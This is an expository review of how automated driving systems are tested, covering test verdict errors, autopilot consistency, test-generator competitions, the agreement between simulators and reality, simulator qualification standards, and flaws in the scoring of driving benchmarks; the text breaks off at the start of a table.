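These percentages also depend on how well one run represents the other cut-ins in its cell. A cell that spans 5 km/h and 5 m contains an unlimited number of cut-ins, so a team that marks it as covered after a single pass assumes that the car would have passed the others.

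### Unfair failures and lucky passes

One has to know whether a test's verdict is right before asking what a pass implies about other tests. Li and colleagues describe two ways the verdict can be wrong.

In a false rejection, the ego vehicle fails a test it could not have passed under the conditions it was designed for. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 5 m, for example, it would have to brake at 10 m/s² from the first instant, which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The TTC threshold in the EU's cut-in rule guards against this. Many search tools have no such limit and give an unavoidable crash an excellent fitness score.

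Li and colleagues collected several checks of how often scripted cars are at fault in simulated accidents. They were at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents reported by the tool AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 reported by DriveFuzz. They were also at fault in all 1,109 accidents from a method that placed them at random and drove them at constant speed. Assigning fault is partly a matter of judgement, and the AV-Fuzzer figure comes from a manual analysis, but misjudgements are unlikely to explain proportions this large. The results also support the carmaker's engineers' doubts that academic scenario generators were realistic.

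In a false acceptance, the ego vehicle passes a test without having handled a hazard. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same speed, which can collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same moment. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 m, they will miss each other even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. A long drive behind a lead car that moves predictably proves little for the same reason. An ego vehicle can also pass a collision test by staying still, so the oracle must also check for progress.

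Li and colleagues avoid both errors by calculating beforehand which tests are hard but possible. The ego vehicle has to cross or join a road on which it must give way. An arriving car approaches on that road at the speed limit, and a stationary car stands beyond the point where the paths meet. Since the ego vehicle has to yield, the arriving car can follow a fixed script without breaking any rule. The ego vehicle can either wait or go. The smallest distances at which it can safely go are

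$$\hat{x}_a = v_l\,T_A(x_e, v_e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{x}_f = B\big(V_A(x_e, v_e)\big).$$

Here $x_e$ is the ego vehicle's distance from the meeting point, $v_e$ is its speed, and $v_l$ is the speed limit for the arriving car. The ego vehicle takes time $T_A$ to reach the point while accelerating, arrives at speed $V_A$, and needs distance $B$ to brake to a stop from that speed. The arriving car must start at least $\hat{x}_a$ before the point, and the stationary car must be at least $\hat{x}_f$ beyond it.

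Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the point and moving at 5 m/s, and the speed limit is 15 m/s. If it accelerates at 2.4 m/s², it reaches the point in 2.5 s at 11 m/s, while the arriving car covers 37.5 m at the speed limit. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 5.5 m/s², it needs 11 m to stop. The hardest test it can pass without waiting therefore puts the arriving car 37.5 m from the point and the stationary car 11 m past it. If either distance is shorter, the ego vehicle should wait. If the arriving car starts more than 60 m from the point, the ego vehicle gets there first even if it stays at 5 m/s, so getting there safely would not show that it had detected the other car.

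The method needs estimates of how the vehicle accelerates and brakes, which testers can measure. It handles only one conflict at a time, so it cannot be used for a junction with three cars and a pedestrian. For single conflicts, it is clearly better than searching for crashes and then determining who was at fault.

### What eight autopilots did

If a car that passed one test also passed the easier ones, finding the hardest test it could pass would save a great deal of work. Li and colleagues call an autopilot with this property rational. They tested eight openly available autopilots in four kinds of conflict: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at yield signs and crossing at traffic lights. Four of the autopilots have separate modules, and the other four are end-to-end AI systems.

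| Autopilot | Design | Unsafe decisions at the boundary between waiting and going, yield-sign crossings | Highest rate of safety failures after passing a harder test | Consistent braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 55.4% | 3.9% | No |
| Autoware | Modular | 61.2% | None reported | No |
| CARLA | Modular | 47.5% | None reported | No |
| LGSVL | Modular | 58.1% | None reported | Yes |
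| InterFuser | End-to-end | 65.5% | 3.8% | No |
| MILE | End-to-end | 60.3% | 7.3% | No |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 71.5% | 4.2% | No |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Failed at all distances | 4.9% | No |

The percentages are shares of test cases that Li and colleagues placed around the most difficult point, so they don't measure how often these systems would crash in ordinary traffic. The most common error was to go when there was no longer enough room.

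Five of the eight autopilots, including all four end-to-end systems, failed some tests despite passing harder ones. Testing only the hardest cases would have missed these failures. Some autopilots were also irrationally cautious. In 12.7% of the merging tests, Apollo waited although it had passed harder tests by going. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, even though this should have made no difference.

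The other property they examined is determinacy. Suppose a car brakes from 30 m/s and stops in time, passing through 27.5 m/s at some distance from the obstacle. If the autopilot is determinate, a new test that starts at that speed and distance should end the same way. A car that always brakes at 6 m/s² meets this condition. From 30 m/s it needs 75 m to stop, and it uses the first 12 m to slow to 27.5 m/s, which leaves 63 m. Stopping in a new test that starts at 27.5 m/s also takes 63 m.

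Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL behaved this way. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 m more.

None of the eight accelerated consistently either. In one test, the CARLA autopilot started 11.05 m from a crossing point at 5.0 m/s, with an arriving car 27.6 m away. After 2.7 m, it had reached 6.3 m/s and the arriving car was 20.75 m away. The autopilot then got through safely. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that mid-test state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two cars collided.

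This means testers can't save runs with Apollo by counting a successful stop from 30 m/s as evidence about every slower speed the car passed through on the way. That inference is wrong by 26 m. Speed and distance evidently don't capture everything that determines what the autopilot does next, so two runs in the same cell of a coverage table may be quite different tests. Li and colleagues conclude that without determinacy, even checking that a car stops before an obstacle could take an infinite number of tests.

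One could object that the fresh starts are artificial, because no car on a real road starts out at 27.5 m/s with an autopilot that has only just begun running. If part of the extra distance arises because the software needs a moment to settle or to build up braking, the result exaggerates the danger to passengers. Short simulated scenarios commonly begin with the car already moving, so the same objection casts doubt on those tests too. An inconsistent autopilot can also be safe if it always leaves enough room, but a tester can't establish this from a handful of runs.

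These are open systems that researchers use, and the results don't show how the private software in commercial robotaxis behaves. They do show that a tester has to check the assumptions of rationality and determinacy. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to have both properties. A tester could then run the hardest passable case from the greatest relevant distance, at a series of starting speeds, and infer most of the other results. But they find it hard to imagine guaranteeing rationality by design in an end-to-end system, the kind the industry has been moving towards.

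### A shared benchmark for test generators

Researchers who build test generators have competed for several years at the annual workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT). Entrants submit a program that generates tests, and the organisers run all the programs on the same driving systems. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the rules.

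Each test is a road, which the generator defines as a series of points on a map 200 m square. The organisers' software joins the points into a flat, two-lane road through grass on a sunny day. The road may not cross itself or turn too sharply. A driving agent then has to follow it in the BeamNG.tech simulator without leaving the right-hand lane. One agent, BeamNG.AI, comes with the simulator and has access to the shape of the whole road in advance. The other, Dave-2, is a neural network that steers from camera images. Each generator gets three hours per run and several runs per agent. Entrants can practise on both agents, but they don't see the final experimental settings.

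The organisers score the variety of failures, since a generator that finds the same bend a hundred times has found one problem. They describe each failure by four features, such as the sharpest curve and the variation in steering, and divide each feature into ten intervals. A generator earns credit for the cells it reaches on this map. In the 2024 contest, Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, also grouped similar failures into clusters and computed

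$$\text{Diversity} = 0.5\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.25\,E,$$

where $F$ is coverage of the feature map, $C$ is the share of clusters the generator reached, and $E$ is how evenly it spread its failures among them. The final score is the average over the two agents.

CRAG, which combines combinatorial testing with search, won with a score of 0.41, ahead of AmbieGenVAE with 0.24 and OptAngle with 0.13. On BeamNG.AI, however, OptAngle found an average of 167 failures per run and CRAG only 41. The organisers' choice of scoring method is sensible, but the ranking depends heavily on it, because last-placed OptAngle would have won if they had counted failures over both agents.

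In 2025 the task changed from inventing roads to selecting useful tests from an existing set. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, received one entry, while a sister contest at a software testing conference, which the same team describes in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), attracted five. In 2026 the task changed again. Tools now had to put tests in order so that the failing ones came first, using random samples from 32,580 tests whose results the organisers already had. The main score was the average percentage of faults detected,

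$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ the number that fail, and $r_i$ the position of the $i$-th failing test. With ten tests of which two fail, a tool scores 0.90 if it puts those two first and 0.10 if it puts them last. Random ordering averages 0.50.

The only entrant at SBFT that year, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79, but that average leaves out the 35,659 of 41,600 sets of tests for which the tool failed to produce any ordering (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). If a tester used random order whenever the tool failed, and random order did as well on those sets as on others, the average would be about 0.54. The sister contest at ICST had four entrants (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026, *ICST Tool Competition 2026*). RoadFury scored best, with 0.80, and handled every set. EagleSemble averaged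 0.78 but produced a valid ordering in only 521 of 3,600 attempts.

Each edition has everything a benchmark needs, including running rules and a partly hidden test, but results are hard to compare from year to year. CRAG won in both 2023 and 2024, but its scores of 0.22 and 0.41 come from different formulas. Scores from 2024 also cannot be compared with those from 2026.

A win also doesn't show that any vehicle is safe, because the competition compares testing tools. The two driving agents only have to keep to their lane on an empty road in good weather. The organisers set them different limits. BeamNG.AI drives at up to 70 km/h and fails when 85% of the car is outside the lane, while Dave-2 drives at up to 25 km/h and fails at 10%. CRAG's averages of 41 failures on BeamNG.AI and 17 on Dave-2 therefore don't show which agent drives better. A tool's success at generating difficult bends also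 doesn't show that it could find a dangerous cut-in, which requires a second car.

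## Do different simulators give the same verdict?

The 2023 and 2024 test-generator competitions simulated every road in BeamNG.tech, so their results don't show whether a car would have failed on the same roads in another simulator. Researchers who repeated tests in a second simulator often got a different verdict, especially for dangerous tests.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a wrong verdict can mislead testers. When a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, the failure stays hidden and testers gain false confidence. When it fails only in simulation, engineers waste time on faults in the simulator instead of faults in the car.

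### How a simulator can turn a pass into a fail

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 25 m ahead and stops. A simple simulator often gives the driving software the true position of every object. If the car brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it stops after 18.75 m, 6.25 m short of the pedestrian. A more detailed simulator generates lidar points or camera images, and the software has to find the pedestrian in them. If this takes half a second longer, the car travels another 7.5 m before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian.

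Vehicle dynamics can have the same effect. Fast simulators often use a bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel. Detailed ones compute the forces on the car's body and tyres. If the braking force in the detailed model takes time to build up and the deceleration averages only 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 m to stop and hits the pedestrian even if it detects them at once.

Simulated road users also behave differently from one simulator to another. In the run with late detection, the car reaches the pedestrian about 2.4 s after they step out. If pedestrians in another simulator keep walking at 2 m/s instead of freezing, the pedestrian will already have crossed a 3.5 m lane by then, and the car passes the test. Testers can avoid this by using the same traffic model in every simulator. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes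 a model that runs in three simulators through a standard interface, with no change to the test scenarios. The simulators can still differ in how they model sensing and the ego vehicle's motion.

Simulators also advance in steps. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) set the CARLA simulator to steps of 0.15 s, and a car at 54 km/h covers 2.25 m in each step. Suppose that car drives past a pedestrian who is 0.9 m to its side, and the tester measures the distance only once per step. If one measurement comes 1.125 m before the closest point and the next 1.125 m after it, both distances are 1.44 m, so the car passes a test that requires 1 m of clearance despite coming within 0.9 m.

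A single simulator can give different verdicts when a tester repeats a run, often because of timing between the simulator and the driving software. A tester who runs a scenario once in each of two simulators therefore can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the simulators or from chance.

### Repeating a test in a second simulator

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, using a straight road with one pedestrian and no buildings or shadows. The two simulators' scenes still differed slightly. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter.

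Borg and colleagues used search-based testing to find 400 dangerous scenarios in each of two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, then ran each set in the other simulator. They counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. Of the 229 violations in PreScan, 78 recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and 45 because the system now detected the pedestrian.

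Results from the two simulators also led to different explanations for the failures. The only explanation that held in both was that the system failed at speeds above 72 km/h. When the researchers moved the Pro-SiVIC scenarios to PreScan, the lowest time to collision (TTC) changed by more than 3.5 s in 195 of 400 cases, partly because the system recorded 4 s whenever its sensor detected nothing. The distance between the pedestrian and the system's warning area was more consistent, changing by at most 1 m in 348 cases. Both simulators have had years of development since, so these figures don't describe the current versions.

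In a 2025 study of simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues found similar disagreement between three other simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They tested three lane-keeping models trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics probably don't explain the differences. Each model drove 16 fairly easy roads ten times in every simulator without failing, but on harder roads the results differed between simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, for example, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

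The researchers called a failure valid if it recurred every time they reran the test in the simulators they had not used to find it. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid. Their own method, MultiSim, runs each candidate road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both give similar results. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid. An older method from *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the tests, reached 65%.

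Part of MultiSim's lead comes from how the researchers counted valid failures. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more to count as valid, while failures found with a single simulator had to recur in two others. The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving model. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for Dave-2, which steers from camera images, but 25% were valid for TCP, which also receives a planned path. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80%.

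Agreement between simulators is also imperfect evidence of a fault in the car. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, so they may share errors. If only one simulator models a wet bend correctly, a tester who demands agreement will discard a real failure that only that simulator reproduces. The method is useful for deciding which failures to investigate first, but disagreement doesn't prove that the car is safe.

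### How cheap simulators miss dangerous cases

Developers sometimes test in a simple simulator to save time, and SimFusion measures how often this changes the verdict. Sorokin and colleagues tested two open driving systems that also run on research cars. They ran Autoware Mini in CARLA and in a simple simulator that comes with it. They ran FrenetiX, which plans a car's path, in BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

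Even these rates make the less detailed simulators look better than they are, because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators found a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten in total. If a detailed simulator failed 20 runs out of 100, a program that passed every run without simulating anything would agree with it 80% of the time. When the verdicts differed, the less detailed simulator had usually missed a failure.

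SimFusion is a testing tool designed to predict these disagreements. A classifier uses the scenario's parameters to estimate the probability that both simulators will give the same verdict. If the probability is above 0.8, SimFusion uses the low-fidelity simulator, and otherwise the high-fidelity one. The researchers later took a sample of tests that had passed at low fidelity and ran them at high fidelity. In emergency braking with Autoware Mini, 20% failed, and with FrenetiX, 16% failed. The classifier had predicted agreement for these tests, so low-fidelity passes without such a filter might well be less reliable. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so it is hard to judge how precise the two figures are.

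The researchers also gave each method the same amount of time to search for failures. The table shows the average number of high-fidelity failures per search.

| Test | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

In the cut-in test, the low-fidelity search ran about 610 scenarios each time and found no confirmed failures. The search with the detailed simulator ran about half as many and found 129. Using a low-fidelity simulator alone can therefore waste time, though it saves time on easy cases when a program decides where to use it. The table leaves out classifier training time, which includes 7.4 hours to collect data for Autoware Mini.

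The reference in this study is itself a simulator. A failure in CARLA that the less compute-intensive simulator missed could be a false alarm, and both simulators could miss a failure that would happen on a road. The 20% and 16% are rates of disagreement with CARLA and BeamNG.tech, and nobody has compared these tests with real driving.

### Moving an existing test set to another simulator

A shared set of tests would be more useful if developers could run it in whichever simulator they have. Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2025) tried this in *OpenCat* with SensoDat, a set of 32,580 road tests. Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024) had published SensoDat with results and data from 81 simulated sensors, so that other researchers could work on testing without running resource-intensive simulations.

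SensoDat describes its roads in OpenDRIVE, a common format for road networks, but the Udacity simulator builds a road from a smooth curve through a series of points. OpenCat works out the centre line of each original road and converts it into such a curve. Its developers measured the conversion's accuracy by the distance between the original points and the new curve, and reported 100% accuracy.

The verdicts still changed. In the original data, 61% of the tests passed. In Udacity, 98% did, and failures fell from 12,654 to 545. The original tests apparently used BeamNG's own driver, which has access to the shape of the whole road, while Ali and colleagues used Dave-2. The change of driver may therefore explain much of the difference. Speed may too, since Dave-2's speed limit was much lower than the one BeamNG's driver had in the 2023 tool competition.

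OpenCat is therefore good evidence about reusing tests, but poor evidence about simulators alone. A road that is difficult for one driver at one speed may be easy for another. The 2026 tool competitions also used 32,580 tests, presumably the same ones. A program that learned to pick out the failures in that set would find few in Udacity, where fewer than 2% of the tests fail.

### Checking a simulator against real driving

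To find out which simulator is right, engineers have to compare each one with a real car. They can drive a scenario on a track, record the car's position, speed, braking and sensor data, and then recreate the scenario in the simulator. Given the recorded brake commands, the simulated car should stop in about the same distance as the real one, and its lidar should detect a dummy at about the same range. Engineers can then let the driving software control both cars and compare the verdicts. Recordings from public roads can show whether simulated drivers leave realistic gaps, but not how a real driver would have responded if the ego vehicle had acted differently.

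Engineers have to keep some of the recorded drives out of the simulator's development. If they adjust a brake model until it reproduces ten track tests, its success on those ten is weak evidence that it would reproduce an eleventh. A match is also evidence only for similar conditions. A tyre model that fits dry braking from 60 km/h may be wrong for a wet bend at 110 km/h. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) proposes giving each model a formal statement of the conditions in which it is valid, which a developer could compare with the conditions a test requires.

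The same paper distinguishes validity from credibility, which is people's trust in the results. Developers can't create that trust directly, but they can support it with evidence of validity. They also have to show that their test software works as specified. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, the association that maintains OpenDRIVE, explains that the safety standard ISO 26262 requires this for all tools behind a safety-critical decision. A simulator can work as specified and still have a poor tyre model, so engineers have to validate the models separately.

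Researchers seldom trace an error from a sensor or tyre model through to the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% of them reported some form of validation or measurement. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study might show that simulated images look more realistic without showing that the car brakes closer to where it would on a road.

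*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared several test environments with real driving. Software-only tests often failed when the real system succeeded, and sometimes succeeded when it failed. Putting a physical vehicle in the loop reduced the errors in steering and braking, but not those in perception. Mixed reality, in which the car perceives its real surroundings and testers add simulated obstacles, matched real driving most closely. This is encouraging for track tests with virtual pedestrians, but such tests need a physical car and run no faster than real time, so a developer can't run millions of them overnight.

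### When the simulator is a learned model

Some developers now use a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes. It takes recent sensor data and the car's next action, generates what the sensors would record a moment later, and repeats the process. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for several cameras at once, and the world model that Waymo announced in 2026 produces camera and lidar data.

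The main attraction is that the images can resemble those from real cameras much more closely than computer graphics do, which could reduce the perception errors that vehicle-in-the-loop tests leave unsolved. Artists and engineers also don't have to build every street by hand. But Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an image remains synthetic even when a model has learned its appearance from real measurements. Realistic images of a braking lorry also don't establish that it is slowing at a realistic rate.

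A conventional simulator stores the position and speed of every object, so the oracle can calculate distances directly. A world model that generates only images doesn't store these values, so the tester needs another program to estimate the distances, and its errors can change the verdict. The world model also has no separate brake or tyre model to compare with a track test, so engineers have to infer from the generated scene whether the physics is right.

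World models can also generate a different future on each run, so repeating a test gives a failure rate rather than a single verdict. If a car passes all 20 runs of the pedestrian test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, even if the world model is perfect. Two companies may both report a pass when one used 20 runs and the other used 2,000.

Engineers can test a world model by giving it the start of a recorded drive that wasn't in its training data, along with the driver's actual steering and braking, and comparing its prediction with the rest of the recording. This works less well for crashes, which matter most in safety testing but are rare in recordings. If a company trains its driving software and its world model on the same recordings, the two may also fail in the same situations.

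### What ISO/PAS 34506 would make comparable

Until October 2026, there was no international scheme for judging whether a simulator is good enough for testing automated driving, though ISO 34502 (2022), a standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, included a non-binding annex on the subject. On 7 October, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, which sets criteria and procedures for assessing simulators in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.

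According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, qualification covers how a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator may be good enough for one purpose and not another. For example, CommonRoad might be adequate for checking whether a planner chooses a legal lane, but it can't show whether a camera detects a pedestrian at dusk.

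The UN's new rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers could use a qualification to support an application under these rules, but it doesn't replace the requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the document, welcomed it but said the company looked forward to seeing it cover the latest advances in simulation methods. This suggests that the document doesn't fully cover newer methods, perhaps including world models.

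A common scheme would make the evidence about simulators easier to compare. An approval authority could ask two manufacturers the same questions about how they checked their simulators and for what uses, and would have a shared basis for rejecting a poor simulator. At present, each manufacturer can choose how to answer these questions.

The verdicts would still not be comparable. The document does not cover validating individual sensor and vehicle models or evaluating the driving system. Two simulators could also both qualify yet disagree about the same car. Suppose an assessor accepts errors of up to 1 m in stopping distance, and one simulator makes the distance 0.5 m too long while the other makes it 0.5 m too short. If the real car would stop 0.3 m short of a pedestrian, it hits the pedestrian in the first simulator and stops 0.8 m short in the second. Search-based testing is designed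 to find such close calls, so these disagreements could be common in the tests that developers care about most.

ISO/TS 21934-2 (2024) sets out how to use simulation to estimate the safety benefit of technologies that act before a crash. Its stated purpose is to make results comparable between different assessments and tools. A similar effort for automated driving would need reference scenarios with published track results, which developers would run in every qualified simulator. If one simulator tended to stop cars half a metre late, an authority could then see this and allow for it when comparing results.

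## What do the public driving leaderboards measure?

University researchers already share several benchmarks for driving models, with fixed tasks and public rankings. Most entries are research models that plan a path directly from sensor data. The rankings depend heavily on how each benchmark defines good driving, and models with no sensor data about the road scored well on one early test.

### How a blind model scored well on nuScenes

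nuScenes is a dataset of city drives with camera, lidar and radar recordings. To use it as a planning test, researchers give a model the data from one moment of a drive and ask where the car should go over the next few seconds. They then compute the displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert,$$

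where $\hat{x}_t$ is the planned position at time step $t$, $x_t$ the human driver's position, and $T$ the number of steps.

A model can do well on this measure without any information about the car's surroundings. Suppose the car is going straight at 10 m/s and the driver eases off slightly, averaging 9.8 m/s. A model that assumes constant speed is wrong by 0.2 m after one second, 0.4 m after two and 0.6 m after three, so its average error is 0.4 m. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), who created the Bench2Drive benchmark, note that the car goes straight in about 75% of nuScenes frames. Even braking can often be predicted from the car's own motion. If the driver has already begun to slow for a red light, a model can use the deceleration to predict the car's path without detecting the light.

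In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a small network given only the car's own motion could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. When Jia and colleagues had a model of this kind, AD-MLP, drive a simulated car, it scored 18.05 out of 100 and completed no route successfully.

Displacement error also penalises safe departures from the human's path, as in the plastic bag example. It does not depend on the direction of the departure, so a path half a metre too close to a cyclist gets the same error as one half a metre too far away.

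### What came after displacement error

A closed-loop test avoids these problems, but it is hard to run on recorded data. Once the model leaves the human driver's path, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would see. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces how benchmark designers' approaches to this problem have shifted.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Do its actions change what follows? | Main score |
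|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Real sensor data | No | Distance from the human driver's path |
| nuPlan | Positions of road users, as boxes | Yes, in its closed-loop tests | Several driving measures combined |
| CARLA Leaderboard | Simulated sensor data | Yes | Driving score over long routes |
| NAVSIM | Real sensor data | No, though version 2 adds follow-up scenes | PDM score for a four-second plan |
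| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data | Yes | Driving score over 220 short routes |
| WOD-E2E, from Waymo | Real camera data from rare situations | No | Agreement with human raters' preferences |

nuPlan made the loop closed by leaving out the images, so it tests planning but not perception. In its 2023 challenge, the entry that ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop. WOD-E2E keeps the open loop but changes the standard of comparison. Human raters judge alternative paths, so a plan can earn a good score without copying what the driver did.

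### The NAVSIM score for a single scene

NAVSIM gives a model real sensor data from one moment and asks for a four-second path. A simulated car then follows that path while the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The result is the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

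NC measures whether the car is at fault in a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP, or ego progress, is how far the car travels along its route relative to how far a rule-based planner could safely get. TTC measures whether the time to collision becomes too short, and C measures comfort. Each score is between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the total by 100.

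Suppose a van blocks half of the lane ahead. One model steers round it, passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress. Its score is $(5 \times 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12$, or about 92 out of 100. Another swings too wide and mounts the pavement, so its DAC and its score are both 0. A third stops behind the van and makes no progress, but passes everything else and scores $7/12$, or about 58. *MORE* (2026) notes that hitting a static object, such as a traffic cone, lowers the score less than other collisions that are the car's fault.

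NAVSIM computes this score for each scene, then averages the scores over the 12,146 scenes in the standard test. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) and *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) both warn that readers can't recover the total from the component averages that papers publish. For example, if one scene is perfect and in another the car leaves the road and gets 0 for both DAC and progress (EP), the scores are 100 and 0, which average 50. But the average DAC and EP are both 0.5, so the formula gives $0.5 \times 9.5/12$, or about 40. For UniAD, a well-known research model, the published averages give 79.3, while its published score is 83.4. The published score is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores 0 can't lose more points.

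Version 2 adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, and waives some penalties if the human driver broke the same rule. Its harder test, navhard, has 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic follow-ups, which show the model what it might see after straying from the recorded path. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) explains that navhard multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score of its follow-ups, giving more weight to those close to where the plan ended. The model still makes one plan per scene and never revises it as it drives.

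### The driving score for a whole route

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator. Its 220 short routes each contain one difficult situation, such as a cut-in or a blocked lane, and the other traffic reacts to the car. The driving score is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij},$$

where $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, $m_i$ the number of infractions on that route, and $p_{ij}$ the penalty factor for each. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle gets $90 \times 0.70 \times 0.60$, or 37.8.

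Because the penalties multiply, a car can sometimes score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route. A car that finishes with that red light and that collision scores 42, but one that stops for good at the halfway point, before either infraction, scores 50. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts both runs as failures.

Multiplying the penalties also makes scores depend on route length. A car that runs one red light per kilometre scores 70 on a 1 km route and less than 3 on a 10 km route, although it drives no worse. This may partly explain why, in 2024, models scored below 10 on the long routes of CARLA Leaderboard version 2 but far higher on the short routes of Bench2Drive.

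### How the protocol alone changes a score

Researchers have used two protocols on Bench2Drive's routes. The CARLA Leaderboard version 2 protocol treats driving too slowly as an infraction and multiplies the driving score by a penalty for it. The Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately, as "efficiency" relative to surrounding traffic, and allows more time. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results under both.

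| Model | DS, CARLA Leaderboard v2 protocol | DS, Bench2Drive protocol | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 198 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 187 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 70 |

Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points when the protocol changes. DriveAdapter, which drives much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, gains 21 points and moves above Hydra-MDP in the ranking. Both protocols are valid, but a paper that compares its method with a rival using scores from different protocols can report an improvement that doesn't exist.

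The test software can also do some of the driving. Many models output a path, and a controller turns it into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path. When they disabled this on a 10-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, another early model, barely changed. A program that used no sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 48.57.

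They also found that the route points lay much farther ahead during testing than in the training data. With both problems corrected on all 220 routes, VAD led UniAD by 46.18 to 37.58, whereas in the published results UniAD leads by 45.81 to 42.35. Only these two of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran use the default controller, so the steering problem doesn't cast doubt on the newest scores.

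Bench2Drive's comfort score is more flawed because it rewards cars for standing still. It divides a run into one-second segments and gives credit for each comfortable one, so a car stuck in traffic keeps earning credit. Moving cars almost never earned credit because of mistakes in units and sampling rates. Across the eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still.

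### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good driving?

Closed-loop tests can take hours per model, so researchers would like to predict their results from quick open-loop scores. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared published results from both kinds of test using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

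| Open-loop measure | Models | Reported ρ with closed-loop driving score |
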